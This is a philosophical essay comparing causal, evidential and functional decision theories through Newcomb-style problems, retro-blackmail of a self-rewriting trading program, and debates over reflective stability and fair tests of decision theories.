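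It works much less well for the ancient snapshot, because nobody was shaping anybody's dispositions a billion years ago. To move the critical point back that far, we would have to drop the requirement that the opportunity be natural, and that requirement was the main advantage of Fisher's theory over Gauthier's unspecified time.

The move may also spoil Fisher's verdict about Susan, whose smoking is only a symptom of the condition that gives people cancer. If we go back far enough to find a cause of the prediction, we may also find a cause of the condition. A billion years ago, Susan's "disposition to smoke" could only have been an arrangement of matter that would eventually lead to her smoking, and such an arrangement may well do so *by* giving her the condition. If we rank these arrangements by their effects, the ones that lead to abstaining look healthier, so Susan should apparently not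 smoke.

Another reply draws on Greene's view that a case doesn't test an agent's way of making decisions if the prediction was made before she was born. He compares testing decision theories to an experiment in which we vary the theory an agent uses and see how well she does. The experiment begins when the agent can adopt a theory, and by then nothing can change the prediction. If we began any earlier, we would be testing an "agent generator", the process that produces agents of one sort or another.

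This is a principled place to stop, and it would let Fisher accept two-boxing in the extreme cases. But it concedes something to the two-boxer, who has always said that the one-boxer gets her million because of what someone detected in her earlier, not because she chose well. The two-boxer may ask why that explanation is acceptable when the predictor acted the day before the agent was born but not when the predictor acted last Friday. Greene can answer that by last Friday the agent already had a way of making decisions, and the predictor was studying it. But the boundary can't be exactly at birth, because a month-old baby has no decision theory either.

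Greene's reply also doesn't help the agent who rewrites herself on Tuesday. She had been following CDT for years by Monday, so the Monday predictor left the box empty.

### Retro-blackmail

Other people may be able to obtain an "earlier reading" of a program at any time, because a copy of its original source code could still be in somebody's files however often the program has rewritten itself. Soares and Fallenstein use this to construct a case in which CDT does badly because it ignores early readings.

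They begin with an ordinary case of blackmail. A program has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher who is known to be honest can perfectly predict what a program will do if he has its code. He has written a virus that would cost him and the program $150 million each. Once he releases it, only a $100 million payment from the program can stop it. He is very risk-averse, so he will release the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay.

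Once the virus is out, a program that follows CDT pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus. But suppose the program learns of the danger before he obtains its code, while it can still rewrite itself. If it makes itself refuse all such demands, he will read the new code and will not release the virus. The rewrite saves the program $100 million, so CDT recommends paying up to that amount for it.

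In what Soares and Fallenstein call retro-blackmail, the researcher works from the program's *original* code. The program knows this and can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. He knows it can, and accounts for this by working out what a program with the original code would do with the opportunity.

From the program's point of view, the researcher's decision depends on a simulated copy that starts from the original code. He will release the virus unless the copy would rewrite itself to refuse. The table shows the real program's losses.

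| | The copy declines the rewrite, so the virus is released | The copy accepts it, so there is no virus |
|---|---|---|
| The program declines the rewrite and would pay | $100 million | $0 |
| The program accepts the rewrite and would refuse | $150 million | $0 |

Under CDT, the program holds fixed what the copy does, because its own choice has no causal influence on the copy. If s is the program's degree of belief that the copy declines, declining has an expected loss of s × $100 million and accepting has an expected loss of s × $150 million. Accepting is never better, and it is worse whenever s is above zero, so the program declines.

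But the copy runs the same code and faces the same question, so it declines too. The researcher works this out and releases the virus, and the program pays him $100 million. If the original code had led the program to accept the rewrite, the copy would have accepted too, and the program would have lost nothing.

CDT gives opposite advice about the same commitment in the two cases. When the researcher will read the new code, the program should pay up to $100 million to become an agent that refuses. When he works from the original code, it should pay an amount that depends on s to avoid becoming one. If the program is certain that the copy will decline, avoiding the commitment is worth up to $50 million, so Soares and Fallenstein give $49 million as a price it would pay.

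An earlier warning wouldn't help, because even if the program could rewrite itself before the researcher obtained the original code, the rewrite wouldn't change that code. The program would have a causal reason to destroy every surviving copy of the code if it could, but not to become the kind of agent that nobody would want to blackmail.

Greene's reply to the before-birth cases seems not to cover this one. The researcher reads a finished program, including its decision theory, and decides based on what he finds, rather than predicting what sort of program someone will eventually write. A different theory in the original code would therefore change what he does. The designers are the ones who can vary that theory, and causal reasoning leads them to a different conclusion. While they are still writing the code, their choice of theory influences what a later blackmailer will read. By the standard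 of CDT, they should therefore give the program some other theory that would lead it to accept the rewrite, because they can't rely on a program with CDT to repair itself.

A two-boxer can accept all of this. Retro-blackmail has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with declining in place of taking both boxes. She will say that a program that already has the original code does best by declining, and that it is unlucky to have that code. The argument that would have saved the program relies on the program's choice also settling the copy's, which causal theorists deny. So the case is unlikely to change her mind about which choice is rational, but it does count against the hope that self-correction makes the dispute unimportant in practice.

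Another objection is that refusing protects the program only from blackmailers who would be deterred by it. As a commenter on Soares's post pointed out, people who spread ransomware often can't tell in advance who will pay, and a blackmailer might commit himself to going ahead regardless. Suppose a share u of potential blackmailers release the virus whatever they predict, and the rest release it only if they expect payment. A program that always pays loses $100 million to each potential blackmailer, while one that never pays loses an average of u × $150 million, so refusing is better only if u is less than two-thirds. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the researcher is so cautious that u is zero, which makes the commitment look more clearly desirable than it might be elsewhere.

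### The successor of EDT

Soares and Fallenstein say in one sentence that EDT is unstable in a similar way, for similar reasons. Another of their blackmail cases illustrates this. The trading program now follows EDT and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is no scandal and he predicts that the program will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't, he sends it a message asking for $100 million. Otherwise he sends nothing. The message explains all this.

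When the program receives the message, its expected loss is $100 million if it pays, since paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and $150 million if it refuses, since refusing is evidence of one. Under EDT it therefore pays, though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

Before any message arrives, a program that would pay has a 99.6% chance of losing $100 million to the predictor and a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million to a scandal, for an expected loss of $100.2 million. A program that would refuse loses money only if there is a scandal, for an expected loss of $0.6 million. At this stage, a program's decision to make itself refuse is no evidence about the scandal, so a follower of EDT should make itself refuse if it can.

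Under CDT, a rewrite comes too late once the predictor has read the agent, whereas under EDT it comes too late once the agent has learned the relevant fact. In the game with two predictors, a follower of EDT takes one box from each pair and gets $2,000,000 without rewriting herself, because one-boxing is still evidence about what the Monday predictor did. But if she looked into Monday's opaque box before rewriting herself on Tuesday, she would make herself take both boxes from that pair.

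### Would it imitate timeless decision theory?

In a 2010 paper, Yudkowsky introduces timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT. Like a follower of FDT, a follower of TDT chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs. He claims that a follower of CDT or EDT who could modify herself would choose to imitate a follower of TDT "on a large class of problems".

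For CDT, that class must exclude problems in which the prediction rests on a reading taken before the agent changes herself. A follower of TDT takes only one box from Monday's pair and only one from Wednesday's. CDT's successor does so only with Wednesday's pair, and on Tuesday a follower of CDT would pay up to $1,000 to avoid becoming an agent who takes only one box from Monday's. The claim fits Yudkowsky's example because the agent in it rewrites herself before the prediction and so causes the predictor to fill the box.

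The class may also exclude some problems that begin after the rewrite. A commenter on Soares's post argues that TDT would fail in a version of Parfit's hitchhiker where the driver reads people no better than an ordinary human does. A CDT agent who rewrote herself before setting out across the desert would make sure that she paid, provided the driver was accurate enough for being disposed to pay to be worth the fare. If the commenter is right about TDT, this agent would have reason to choose a procedure that does better than TDT in this problem.

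## Which decision theories would choose themselves, and does that count in their favour?

A follower of CDT who could rewrite her decision procedure would replace it, and a follower of EDT would do the same in some problems. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against both theories, because they expect a correct theory to recommend its own use. Some causal theorists reply that a theory can be correct even if its followers would do better with another one. Separating several kinds of consistency makes the dispute clearer, because a theory can have one kind and lack another.

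### Plans, desires and strategies

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz defines dynamic consistency for an agent who faces a series of choices. A plan is choosable if she could rationally settle on it in advance, sure that she would follow it. It is implementable if she could rationally do what it says each time she has to choose. Dynamic consistency requires the choosable plans to be exactly the implementable ones. CDT violates this requirement when an agent hears of the boxes on Thursday, before the predictor studies her. She can rationally settle on one-boxing then, but she can't rationally carry out that plan when she chooses on Monday.

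A second principle concerns desires. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. His version of this idea, desire reflection, requires her present preferences to match the ones she expects to have once she knows more. He explains in a note to the published version that people may still foresee changes in their tastes. He argues that EDT violates desire reflection and CDT does not.

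The baseball bets show how EDT can conflict with it. Before the predictor speaks, a follower of EDT prefers to bet on the Yankees, even though she knows that whatever the predictor says, she will then prefer to bet on the Red Sox. This is possible because her bet is evidence about what she will hear. She has a 90% chance of hearing that she will win if she bets on the Yankees, but only a 10% chance if she bets on the Red Sox.

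In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz doubts that EDT violates the principle, because he can derive the principle from a similar one about beliefs. Suppose an agent knows that, after learning something new, she will rationally value an act at x. Then she would value it at x whatever she learned, and the average over those possibilities is also x, so she should already value it at x. But this derivation is about the value of one act. The baseball bettor doesn't know in advance how she will value the Yankees bet, since it will be worth $1 or −$2 to her. She knows only that she will rank it below the other bet, and the derivation doesn't rule out that reversal.

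CDT can satisfy desire reflection even though its followers pay on Thursday for a lawyer to stop them two-boxing on Monday. Even on Thursday, a follower of CDT thinks that taking both boxes on Monday would earn her $1,000 more, since that act won't influence Friday's forecast. But on Thursday she wants to *be* someone who will take one box. Her preference between the two acts never changes, yet she can't carry out the plan she would choose on Thursday.

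A third notion, self-recommendation, comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. He observed in 1982 that choosing a method for a series of decision problems is itself a decision problem, so we can apply a decision rule to it. Meacham turns this into a definition that is relative to a perspective, meaning a set of degrees of belief together with a set of utilities. A rule is self-recommending from a perspective if, when we use it to rank all comprehensive strategies from that perspective, the strategies that describe what its followers would do are among the best.

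No sensible rule would pass from every perspective, so Meacham considers only agents who expect three things of themselves:

- They will revise their beliefs by conditionalising on what they learn. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but expects to forget this before she can bet, would do better to bet on heads regardless than to follow EDT with her later beliefs.
- Their utilities will stay the same, unlike those of the person who goes from caring about happiness to caring only about money.
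- They will almost certainly follow the rule. The alcoholic who expects to drink at the bar doesn't meet this condition.

Even with these restrictions, both standard theories fail. When both boxes are transparent, EDT ranks taking one box whatever one sees far above the strategy its followers carry out. In Satan's Apple, CDT ranks stopping after the first hundred pieces far above taking every piece and getting expelled, which is what its followers do. Both theories pass if we consider only agents who can bind themselves, but Meacham thinks this is no defence of them, for the same reasons he rejects the Binding Principle.

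A decision theory can recommend itself even when its followers do poorly. If the predictor acted before the agent was born, no strategy she adopts can influence the forecast, so CDT ranks two-boxing $1,000 above one-boxing at every point in her life. CDT therefore recommends itself in that problem, though its followers usually leave with only $1,000.

### Twenty cents to avoid Tuesday

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which followers of CDT lose money they could have kept by walking away. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer knows all this.

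Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the $3. Buying is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and a follower of EDT buys nothing. A follower of CDT holds yesterday's prediction fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his degrees of belief that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. Each box contains money unless she predicted that he would take it, so the first is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. By his calculation, that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty. He could foresee that he would regret the purchase, whatever the technical status of desire reflection.

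Now suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she won't make the offer at all. He cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He expects to buy a box on Tuesday and, like an outside observer, he expects that purchase to lose him $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He is then certain to lose $0.20, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

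CDT's followers also change their minds in Newcomb's problem, but there they can point to the predictor's Friday study, which happened in between. As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer learns nothing new, his goals stay the same and the seller has already made her prediction. He values the purchase differently only because it was a later choice on Monday and is his present choice on Tuesday.

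The seller needs to do only slightly better than chance, which weakens the reply a causal theorist might make, that no one could predict such a buyer. If she is right 55% of the time about which box he will take, she can put $2.10 in the other one. He will still think that one of the boxes is worth at least $1.05, and he will lose about five and a half cents on average. People are at least this predictable in similar games. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. Tossing a coin would help the buyer, but the seller could empty both boxes if she sees him do it.

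The buyer could avoid this problem and still be a two-boxer if he refused to settle on a single set of probabilities and judged each purchase by the least favourable set he takes seriously. For each box, at least one of these sets makes it probably empty, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because doing so gets him $1,000 more whatever the probabilities. The case therefore counts against CDT in its usual form, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is rational.

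Letting the buyer bind himself doesn't repair the usual form of CDT either. If he could bind himself on Monday, he would no longer pay $0.20 to avoid Tuesday's offer. He would bind himself to buy whichever box he thought more likely to be full, since neither Monday's choice nor Tuesday's can influence Sunday's prediction. CDT would then recommend itself, as Meacham's restriction to agents who can bind themselves would lead us to expect. But if the seller predicts bound buyers as accurately as unbound ones, the buyer would lose $0.25 on average, instead of the $0.20 he would have paid to avoid the offer.

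### Newcomb Insurance

Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, devised a sequential case that Schwarz calls Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

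| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Since she trusts the predictor, she will bet that the forecast was right. Because she will make that bet, CDT allows her to take one box if she expects to take one, and both if she expects to take both. Either way, she carries out a series of acts knowing that a particular alternative would have earned more, since the first row of the table is worse than the last in both columns, and the third is worse than the second in both. Ahmed argues that whatever justifies avoiding dominated acts, as two-boxers do, equally justifies avoiding dominated series. If CDT permits dominated series, he thinks, the usual argument for two-boxing loses its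 motivation.

Schwarz replies that an agent controls only her present choice. The table would describe her decision correctly if she made both choices at once. But she chooses boxes first and bets later, so she can't select a row, and while choosing boxes she can only predict her bet.

In Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, the agent takes one box, bets that the forecast was right and expects about $125. Suppose she could also toss a coin that the predictor can't foresee. The only plan she could then rationally settle on in advance is to toss it and bet that the forecast was wrong, which has an expected value of $75. Choosing one step at a time makes her dynamically inconsistent, but on these figures she does better than she would by following that plan, so dynamic inconsistency need not leave an agent worse off.

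The same defence covers the buyer's decision on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that his wife, who shares his bank account and his beliefs, decides whether to pay the $0.20. If she knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, paying is sensible, and a follower of EDT in her position would pay too. But the objection then applies to Tuesday's purchase, which the wife, using the same evidence he has, expects to lose money on average. A causal theorist still has to explain why he should rely on a more favourable estimate merely because the purchase is his to make. Spohn's 2025 proposal about reflective choice doesn't obviously explain this, since it applies to people who foresee changes in their beliefs or preferences, and the buyer foresees no relevant change before he chooses.

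### Choosing how to choose

Reflective consistency applies when an agent can change her own decision procedure. Yudkowsky has used it to criticise Fisher's theory, which needs a causal base theory to rank the dispositions. He thinks the result resembles precommitment, because it lets the agent's viewpoint at one moment govern her later choices without showing that she would accept this arrangement from her viewpoint at other times.

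He also asks why we should stop after one step. If we can rank dispositions to act, we can also rank dispositions to choose dispositions, and so on. Suppose an agent will choose her disposition on Thursday, but a predictor studied her on Wednesday and filled the box according to the disposition she was going to choose. If we rank dispositions by their effects from Thursday onward, the disposition to two-box is better by $1,000. If we instead rank her ways of choosing dispositions by their effects from Tuesday onward, the best one leads her to choose the disposition to one-box on Thursday, because the predictor will detect it on Wednesday. A predictor who studied her on Monday would cause the same problem for Tuesday's ranking. Each new level helps only by moving the evaluation to an earlier time, and the ranking is causal at every level.

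Someone might reply that these levels aren't really distinct. If a person can change her dispositions, a disposition to acquire a disposition is just a more complicated disposition to act. We could describe her fully by saying what she would do in every situation, including those where she can change herself. This removes the regress, but we would still need a theory for ranking the complete descriptions and a time from which to rank them.

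Yudkowsky suggests looking for a fixed point instead, which is a theory whose follower would choose to keep it if she used it to choose a decision procedure. CDT is not a fixed point, because its follower would usually replace it with another procedure. Yudkowsky claimed that timeless decision theory was a fixed point for simple problems, though he said he knew no good fixed procedure for more complex ones.

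CDT's successors would also choose themselves, which limits what the test can establish. The agent in the earlier example faces one predictor on Monday and another on Wednesday, and on Tuesday she rewrites herself to one-box only for the second. On Friday, someone offers to turn her back into a follower of CDT. Counting only effects from Friday onward, accepting would earn her another $1,000 from Wednesday's pair of boxes. But she now judges procedures by their effects from Tuesday onward. A procedure that accepts such offers would have led the Wednesday predictor to leave the opaque box empty, making her $999,000 worse off, so she declines. She also declines to become a one-boxer for Monday's pair, because by her standard she would lose $1,000 and gain nothing.

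If she had rewritten herself on Sunday or on Thursday, she would defend that successor in the same way. The three procedures earn $2,000,000, $1,001,000 and $2,000, but all are equally stable, because someone who has any one of them sees nothing to gain by switching to another. This is true even of Thursday's successor, which takes both boxes from each pair, as CDT would. We therefore can't use stability to decide which procedure is right, since what each one requires depends on when she adopted it.

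Oesterheld and Conitzer find a similar dependence in a theory they call policy-CDT. One version requires an agent to follow the policy that CDT would have favoured committing to just before the first decision in the scenario. Suppose a predictor scans her on Friday and she chooses between one box and both on Saturday. If Saturday's choice is the first decision, this version requires her to take both boxes. If she also had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the first decision comes before the scan, and she is required to take only one. It is hard to believe that having to make the peppermint decision should change how many boxes she ought to take.

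### Fixing a policy from the prior

Functional decision theory tries to make the higher level unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares state it beside CDT as two rules for picking an act a:

- CDT: maximise E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x]
- FDT: maximise E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

V is the value of the outcome, P the agent's beliefs, G a graph of what depends on what, and x what she has observed. A follower of CDT imagines changing her physical act and treats x as evidence. A follower of FDT imagines changing the output of her decision procedure for the input x, along with everything that depends on it, including accurate predictions. In the second formula, x only identifies which output she imagines changing, so she doesn't use it to rule out possibilities in which she would have observed something else.

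Suppose a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only after predicting that the victim will pay. A follower of CDT who receives the demand pays. A follower of FDT compares two possible outputs of her decision procedure. If the output is to pay, she will receive a demand and lose $1,000. If the output is to refuse, she will receive a demand only when the blackmailer wrongly predicts that she will pay. Let e be the chance of that mistake. Refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so she should refuse if e is below 0.1% and pay if it is above.

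She refuses even after receiving the demand, when refusing will cost her $1,000,000. She wouldn't want to follow CDT even for that day, because she thinks a procedure that made such exceptions would attract more demands. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT is, as far as they know, reflectively stable in problems where the outcome depends only on what agents do, not on which theory they use. Its followers don't need to bind themselves, because they already act as they would have bound themselves to act.

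In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a policy, which assigns an act to every observation she might make. As in Meacham's cohesive decision theory, she can use her prior, the beliefs she had before making any observations, to rank the policies, and then perform the act that the best policy assigns to what she has observed. Writers call such a choice *updateless*.

Such an agent would keep her procedure. Let π be the policy that ranks highest by her prior. If someone later offers her a different procedure, the offer is one more observation, and accepting it and acting on the new procedure is part of another policy, which she has already ranked no higher than π. She still uses the same prior, so the offer doesn't change the ranking. This argument assumes that other people respond only to what she would do. If somebody pays her for having a different procedure, whatever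 it leads her to do, she may have reason to change.

This makes stability almost automatic. Stability follows from never replacing the beliefs used for the ranking, and it would hold for any prior, including a foolish one.

### The cost of early ignorance

Counterfactual mugging shows that an agent may have to give up money for this stability. The psychologist asks for $5 if a coin lands tails, and would have given $1,000,000 after heads to anyone willing to pay after tails. Before the toss, followers of CDT and EDT would gladly bind themselves to pay, provided the psychologist had not yet made his prediction. Without advance warning, they refuse. An updateless agent pays even without warning, so she never wishes she had been able to bind herself.

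Her initial confidence in heads can be very low. If q is the probability that her prior gives to heads, paying is the better policy when

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $5,

which means that q must be more than 1 in 200,001. With a fair coin, one can at least say that heads had a real chance of coming up. But the same calculation applies if the psychologist uses an old fact that she merely hadn't learned yet, such as whether some ancient city stood north or south of a river. Suppose her prior was evenly divided and she now knows that the city stood to the south. "North" was never going to win anybody anything, yet the best policy by her prior is to pay, and it would still be best if he asked for $900,000. Her early ignorance has become a permanent obligation.

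She could avoid this by ranking policies from a later time, after she has learned some history, but she would need a reason to choose that time, and stability doesn't give her one. An agent who starts from complete ignorance pays, while an agent who starts after learning where the city stood refuses, and neither sees any gain in becoming the other. Updateless theories differ depending on the prior, much as CDT's successors differ depending on when the rewrite happens.

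### Supposing the impossible

Another difficulty for FDT is that its followers must suppose things that could not be true. If a procedure outputs "one box" for a certain input, it does so as a matter of mathematics, just as 6,288 + 1,048 equals 7,336. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent must imagine that the procedure gives a different output for that input. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory general account of them. Their formula takes the graph G as given, and they say that working out how to construct it is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

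In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why this is more than a missing detail. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something impossible and accept whatever follows. But everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent who reasoned this way about the output "two boxes" could conclude that the opaque box would be empty, that it would be full and that it would contain a round square. Schwarz also asks whether the agent should hold her procedure's answers to other problems fixed when she imagines it giving a different answer in one. If those answers can change too, she might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

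Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that people often think sensibly about what others would have predicted about them had they themselves been different. An agent needs only this limited ability. That may be enough for Newcomb's problem, where everybody agrees what the predictor's forecast should track. But FDT's claim to stability rests on what its followers would conclude from imagining that they had other outputs. Until somebody says how to work that out in general, we can check the claim only in problems where the answer seems obvious.

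Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act in this problem. This is an ordinary possibility, since such people might exist, and it concerns only her. FDT's supposition covers everybody who uses the same procedure, which he thinks leads to strange advice. In his example, a woman deciding whether to have children is sure that they would make her life miserable, but she values existing even so, and she believes that her father followed FDT when he faced the same choice.

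Suppose, using invented numbers, that never existing is worth 0 to her, life with children 10 and life without them 100. Suppose also that if FDT's output were "no children", there would be a 95% chance that she had never been born. That output is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5, and "have children" is worth 10. Under FDT she should therefore have children and be miserable. A follower of CDT in her place, who already exists and knows it, would live happily without them. Yet the FDT follower would see no gain in giving up FDT if she evaluated the change by the same kind of supposition.

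### Can a correct theory tell us to believe another?

Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that everyone should try to believe some other theory. He argued in *Reasons and Persons* that a theory about what we have reason to do could be self-effacing and still be true. It might be best for each of us to believe something false about reasons, and a true theory could then imply that we should acquire that belief. On this view, CDT's advice to rewrite oneself before meeting a predictor is good because the change is useful, and it doesn't count against CDT.

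Yudkowsky and Soares report that the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve "rational" for procedures that our best theory of rational action endorses. They say that a theory that recommends abandoning it as soon as possible is good for identifying its own flaws, but is not a strong candidate for the correct theory of choice. They add that even followers of CDT would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter had adopted FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory were one whose textbooks should be hidden from her for her own good.

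It is strange for a theory to advise its followers to give it up, but this doesn't always point to a fault in the theory. If a demon rewards everyone who gives up a certain theory, its followers have reason to do so, whatever its content. Newcomb's problem is less contrived, since the predictor responds to acts, but a causal theorist can still explain her change of mind by what happened on Friday. The buyer who pays $0.20 is a more damaging example. He has no new information or goal, and nobody is rewarding him for having a different theory. He pays because he expects to use CDT tomorrow and thinks today that doing so will lose him money.

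There is also another way to change oneself. Schwarz points out that a person who resents blackmail enough to accept ruin rather than pay can follow CDT and still refuse, because refusing is now what she prefers. Someone designing agents for a world like ours could give them pride and concern for others and leave their decision theory alone. In such cases, the wish that one were disposed to act differently isn't necessarily a wish for a different theory of rational choice. (Schwarz's agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks practically never arises.)

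How much the daughter's case proves depends on what makes a decision theory correct. A parent might also hope that a sick daughter overestimates her chances of recovery, if optimism would help her recover, but the estimate's usefulness wouldn't make it accurate. Parfit thinks that a theory of reasons for acting can likewise be useful but false. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, judge decision theories by how well agents who use them get what they want. By that standard, a theory fails if its followers would be better off without it.

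## Is there a fair way to show that one disposition does best?

We can judge decision theories by how well their followers do only if the comparison doesn't favour one theory from the start. Two-boxers have long suspected that Newcomb's problem favours one-boxers, because the predictor pays people for being expected to do what two-boxers consider irrational. Greene tries to settle what a fair comparison would look like by treating the comparison as an experiment.

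### Two experiments on the same boxes

Greene thinks decision theorists should work like a pharmacist testing a medicine, who varies the treatment, keeps other things equal and records what happens to the disease. Unlike the pharmacist, they can calculate the results from the description of a problem. He takes the idea from Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Suppose two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Under standard game theory, neither answer is better, so the players should pick at random, which works half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the best rule the players can find is rational, whatever the reasoning behind it.

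In Newcomb's problem, the result of the experiment depends on what we vary. If we vary acts, we hold fixed everything that an act doesn't influence, including the contents of the opaque box. If we vary decision theories, we give some people a theory that recommends one-boxing and others a theory that recommends two-boxing, and then let the predictor study them. The forecast is now one of the effects we are measuring, so we don't hold it fixed. With a 99% accurate predictor, the average payoffs are:

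| What we vary | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The act, with the opaque box full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The act, with the opaque box empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| The decision theory | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene therefore thinks that a one-boxer needn't reject causal reasoning, and that the two camps disagree about what to vary, not about how to define expected utility. EDT corresponds to a third, less common experiment, which measures a correlation by recording how people who perform each act do on average, without controlling the prediction.

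Both causal experiments give the same result in the smoking case. Neither Susan's act nor her decision theory influences whether she has the condition that causes cancer, so if she abstains because of her decision theory, she only loses the pleasure of smoking.

Varying theories also gives a clear answer in Ahmed's version of the Damascus case, where the man can pay $1 to let a coin that Death can't predict choose his city. Half of those who pay survive, and almost all of those who don't pay die, so theories that recommend paying do better. It is less clear that the *act* of paying is effective, because going to Damascus after a toss seems to have the same effects as going there without one, apart from the lost dollar.

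Greene varies theories because he sees a link between rationality and success. He thinks it would be odd if rationality were a handicap among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. A two-boxer can reply, as usual, that she wants advice about acts. The experiments make the disagreement more precise, but their results can't show which experiment tests rationality.

### What a proper test has to control

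Nozick said only that the agent is enormously confident in the predictor. Strictly, nothing follows about who gets rich, since she may be confident in a fraud. Greene deals with this by constructing what he calls an experimental resolution of the problem:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the problem requires.
2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that the real chances match her degrees of belief.
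3. Work out the average payoff of each act or theory over many repetitions.

If she is 99% confident in the predictor's forecasts, the imagined predictor is right 99% of the time. The test removes her errors by making the imagined world fit her beliefs, so it still concerns the decision as she sees it.

The test must also give her unlimited time and calculating ability. Otherwise a crude theory might win because the better one took too long to apply. Greene regards tests with a time limit as legitimate, but they show how people with limited abilities should decide.

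His most important condition here is that the rewards must not essentially refer to the theory the agent uses. A demon that kills followers of CDT is no evidence against CDT, just as a flu medicine isn't ineffective because somebody poisoned all the patients who took it. Newcomb's predictor meets this condition, since it pays for predicted one-boxing whatever theory leads to it. Greene therefore rejects the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. (He also excludes forecasts made before the agent could have adopted any decision theory.)

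Yudkowsky had proposed a similar restriction in 2010. He calls a problem *decision-determined* if its payoffs depend on nothing about the agent except what sort of choice she makes in decisions she actually faces. In such a problem, someone who takes one box because she always picks the first option in alphabetical order must get the same payoff as someone who takes one box after careful thought.

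The restriction applies to how the payoffs arise, so a record of past results can't show that a problem meets it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken vaccine B was ill for a month. There are two genetic types, and by coincidence only one of them has ever tried B. People of the other type would be ill for only a day if they took it. The problem isn't decision-determined, because the outcome depends on people's genes as well as their choice, even though past results make it look as though the choice alone fixes the outcome.

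Nozick's original problem isn't decision-determined either. In a footnote, he stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin, so two people who both take only one box can be treated differently. Yudkowsky drops this clause and assumes the predictor is equally reliable however people decide.

A causal theorist might prefer a narrower class of problems, in which payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky calls these *action-determined* and agrees that no one can outperform a follower of CDT in them. Holding people responsible only for what they have done also has some appeal. But he thinks the hitchhiker case shows that this class is too narrow for ordinary life. In his version, the driver is completely selfish, will spend $20 on food and petrol, and wants $100 in return. He cares only about whether picking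 up the stranded man will lead to a payment, not whether the man is rational.

Yudkowsky concedes that a real hitchhiker's problem isn't purely decision-determined, because some people blush more easily than others and some wrongly believe they will pay. But he argues that if other people can guess our future choices even slightly better than chance, CDT miscalculates expected payoffs, though perhaps by too little to change what we do.

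He then imagines an agent called Gloria, who fully understands any decision-determined problem she faces and always decides in the way that has the highest expected payoff. Nobody can outperform her in these problems, because everyone who decides alike has the same prospects. Action-determined problems, which suit CDT best, are a special case of decision-determined problems, so she does as well as a follower of CDT in those too. This is a good argument for preferring Gloria's way of deciding, provided we accept Yudkowsky's restriction to decision-determined problems.

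### A million for two-boxers

Schwarz challenges that boundary with Newcomb's Revenge, his case of the demon who rewards two-boxers. The transparent box again holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 if the demon concluded that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's *original* problem, and nothing otherwise.

Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, whatever they think of the original problem. One commenter on Schwarz's post suggested that a follower of FDT would simply commit herself to one-boxing in the original and two-boxing in the revenge case. This doesn't help her, because the demon pays for what she would do in the original. If the predictor and the demon never make mistakes, the payoffs are:

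| What she would do in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

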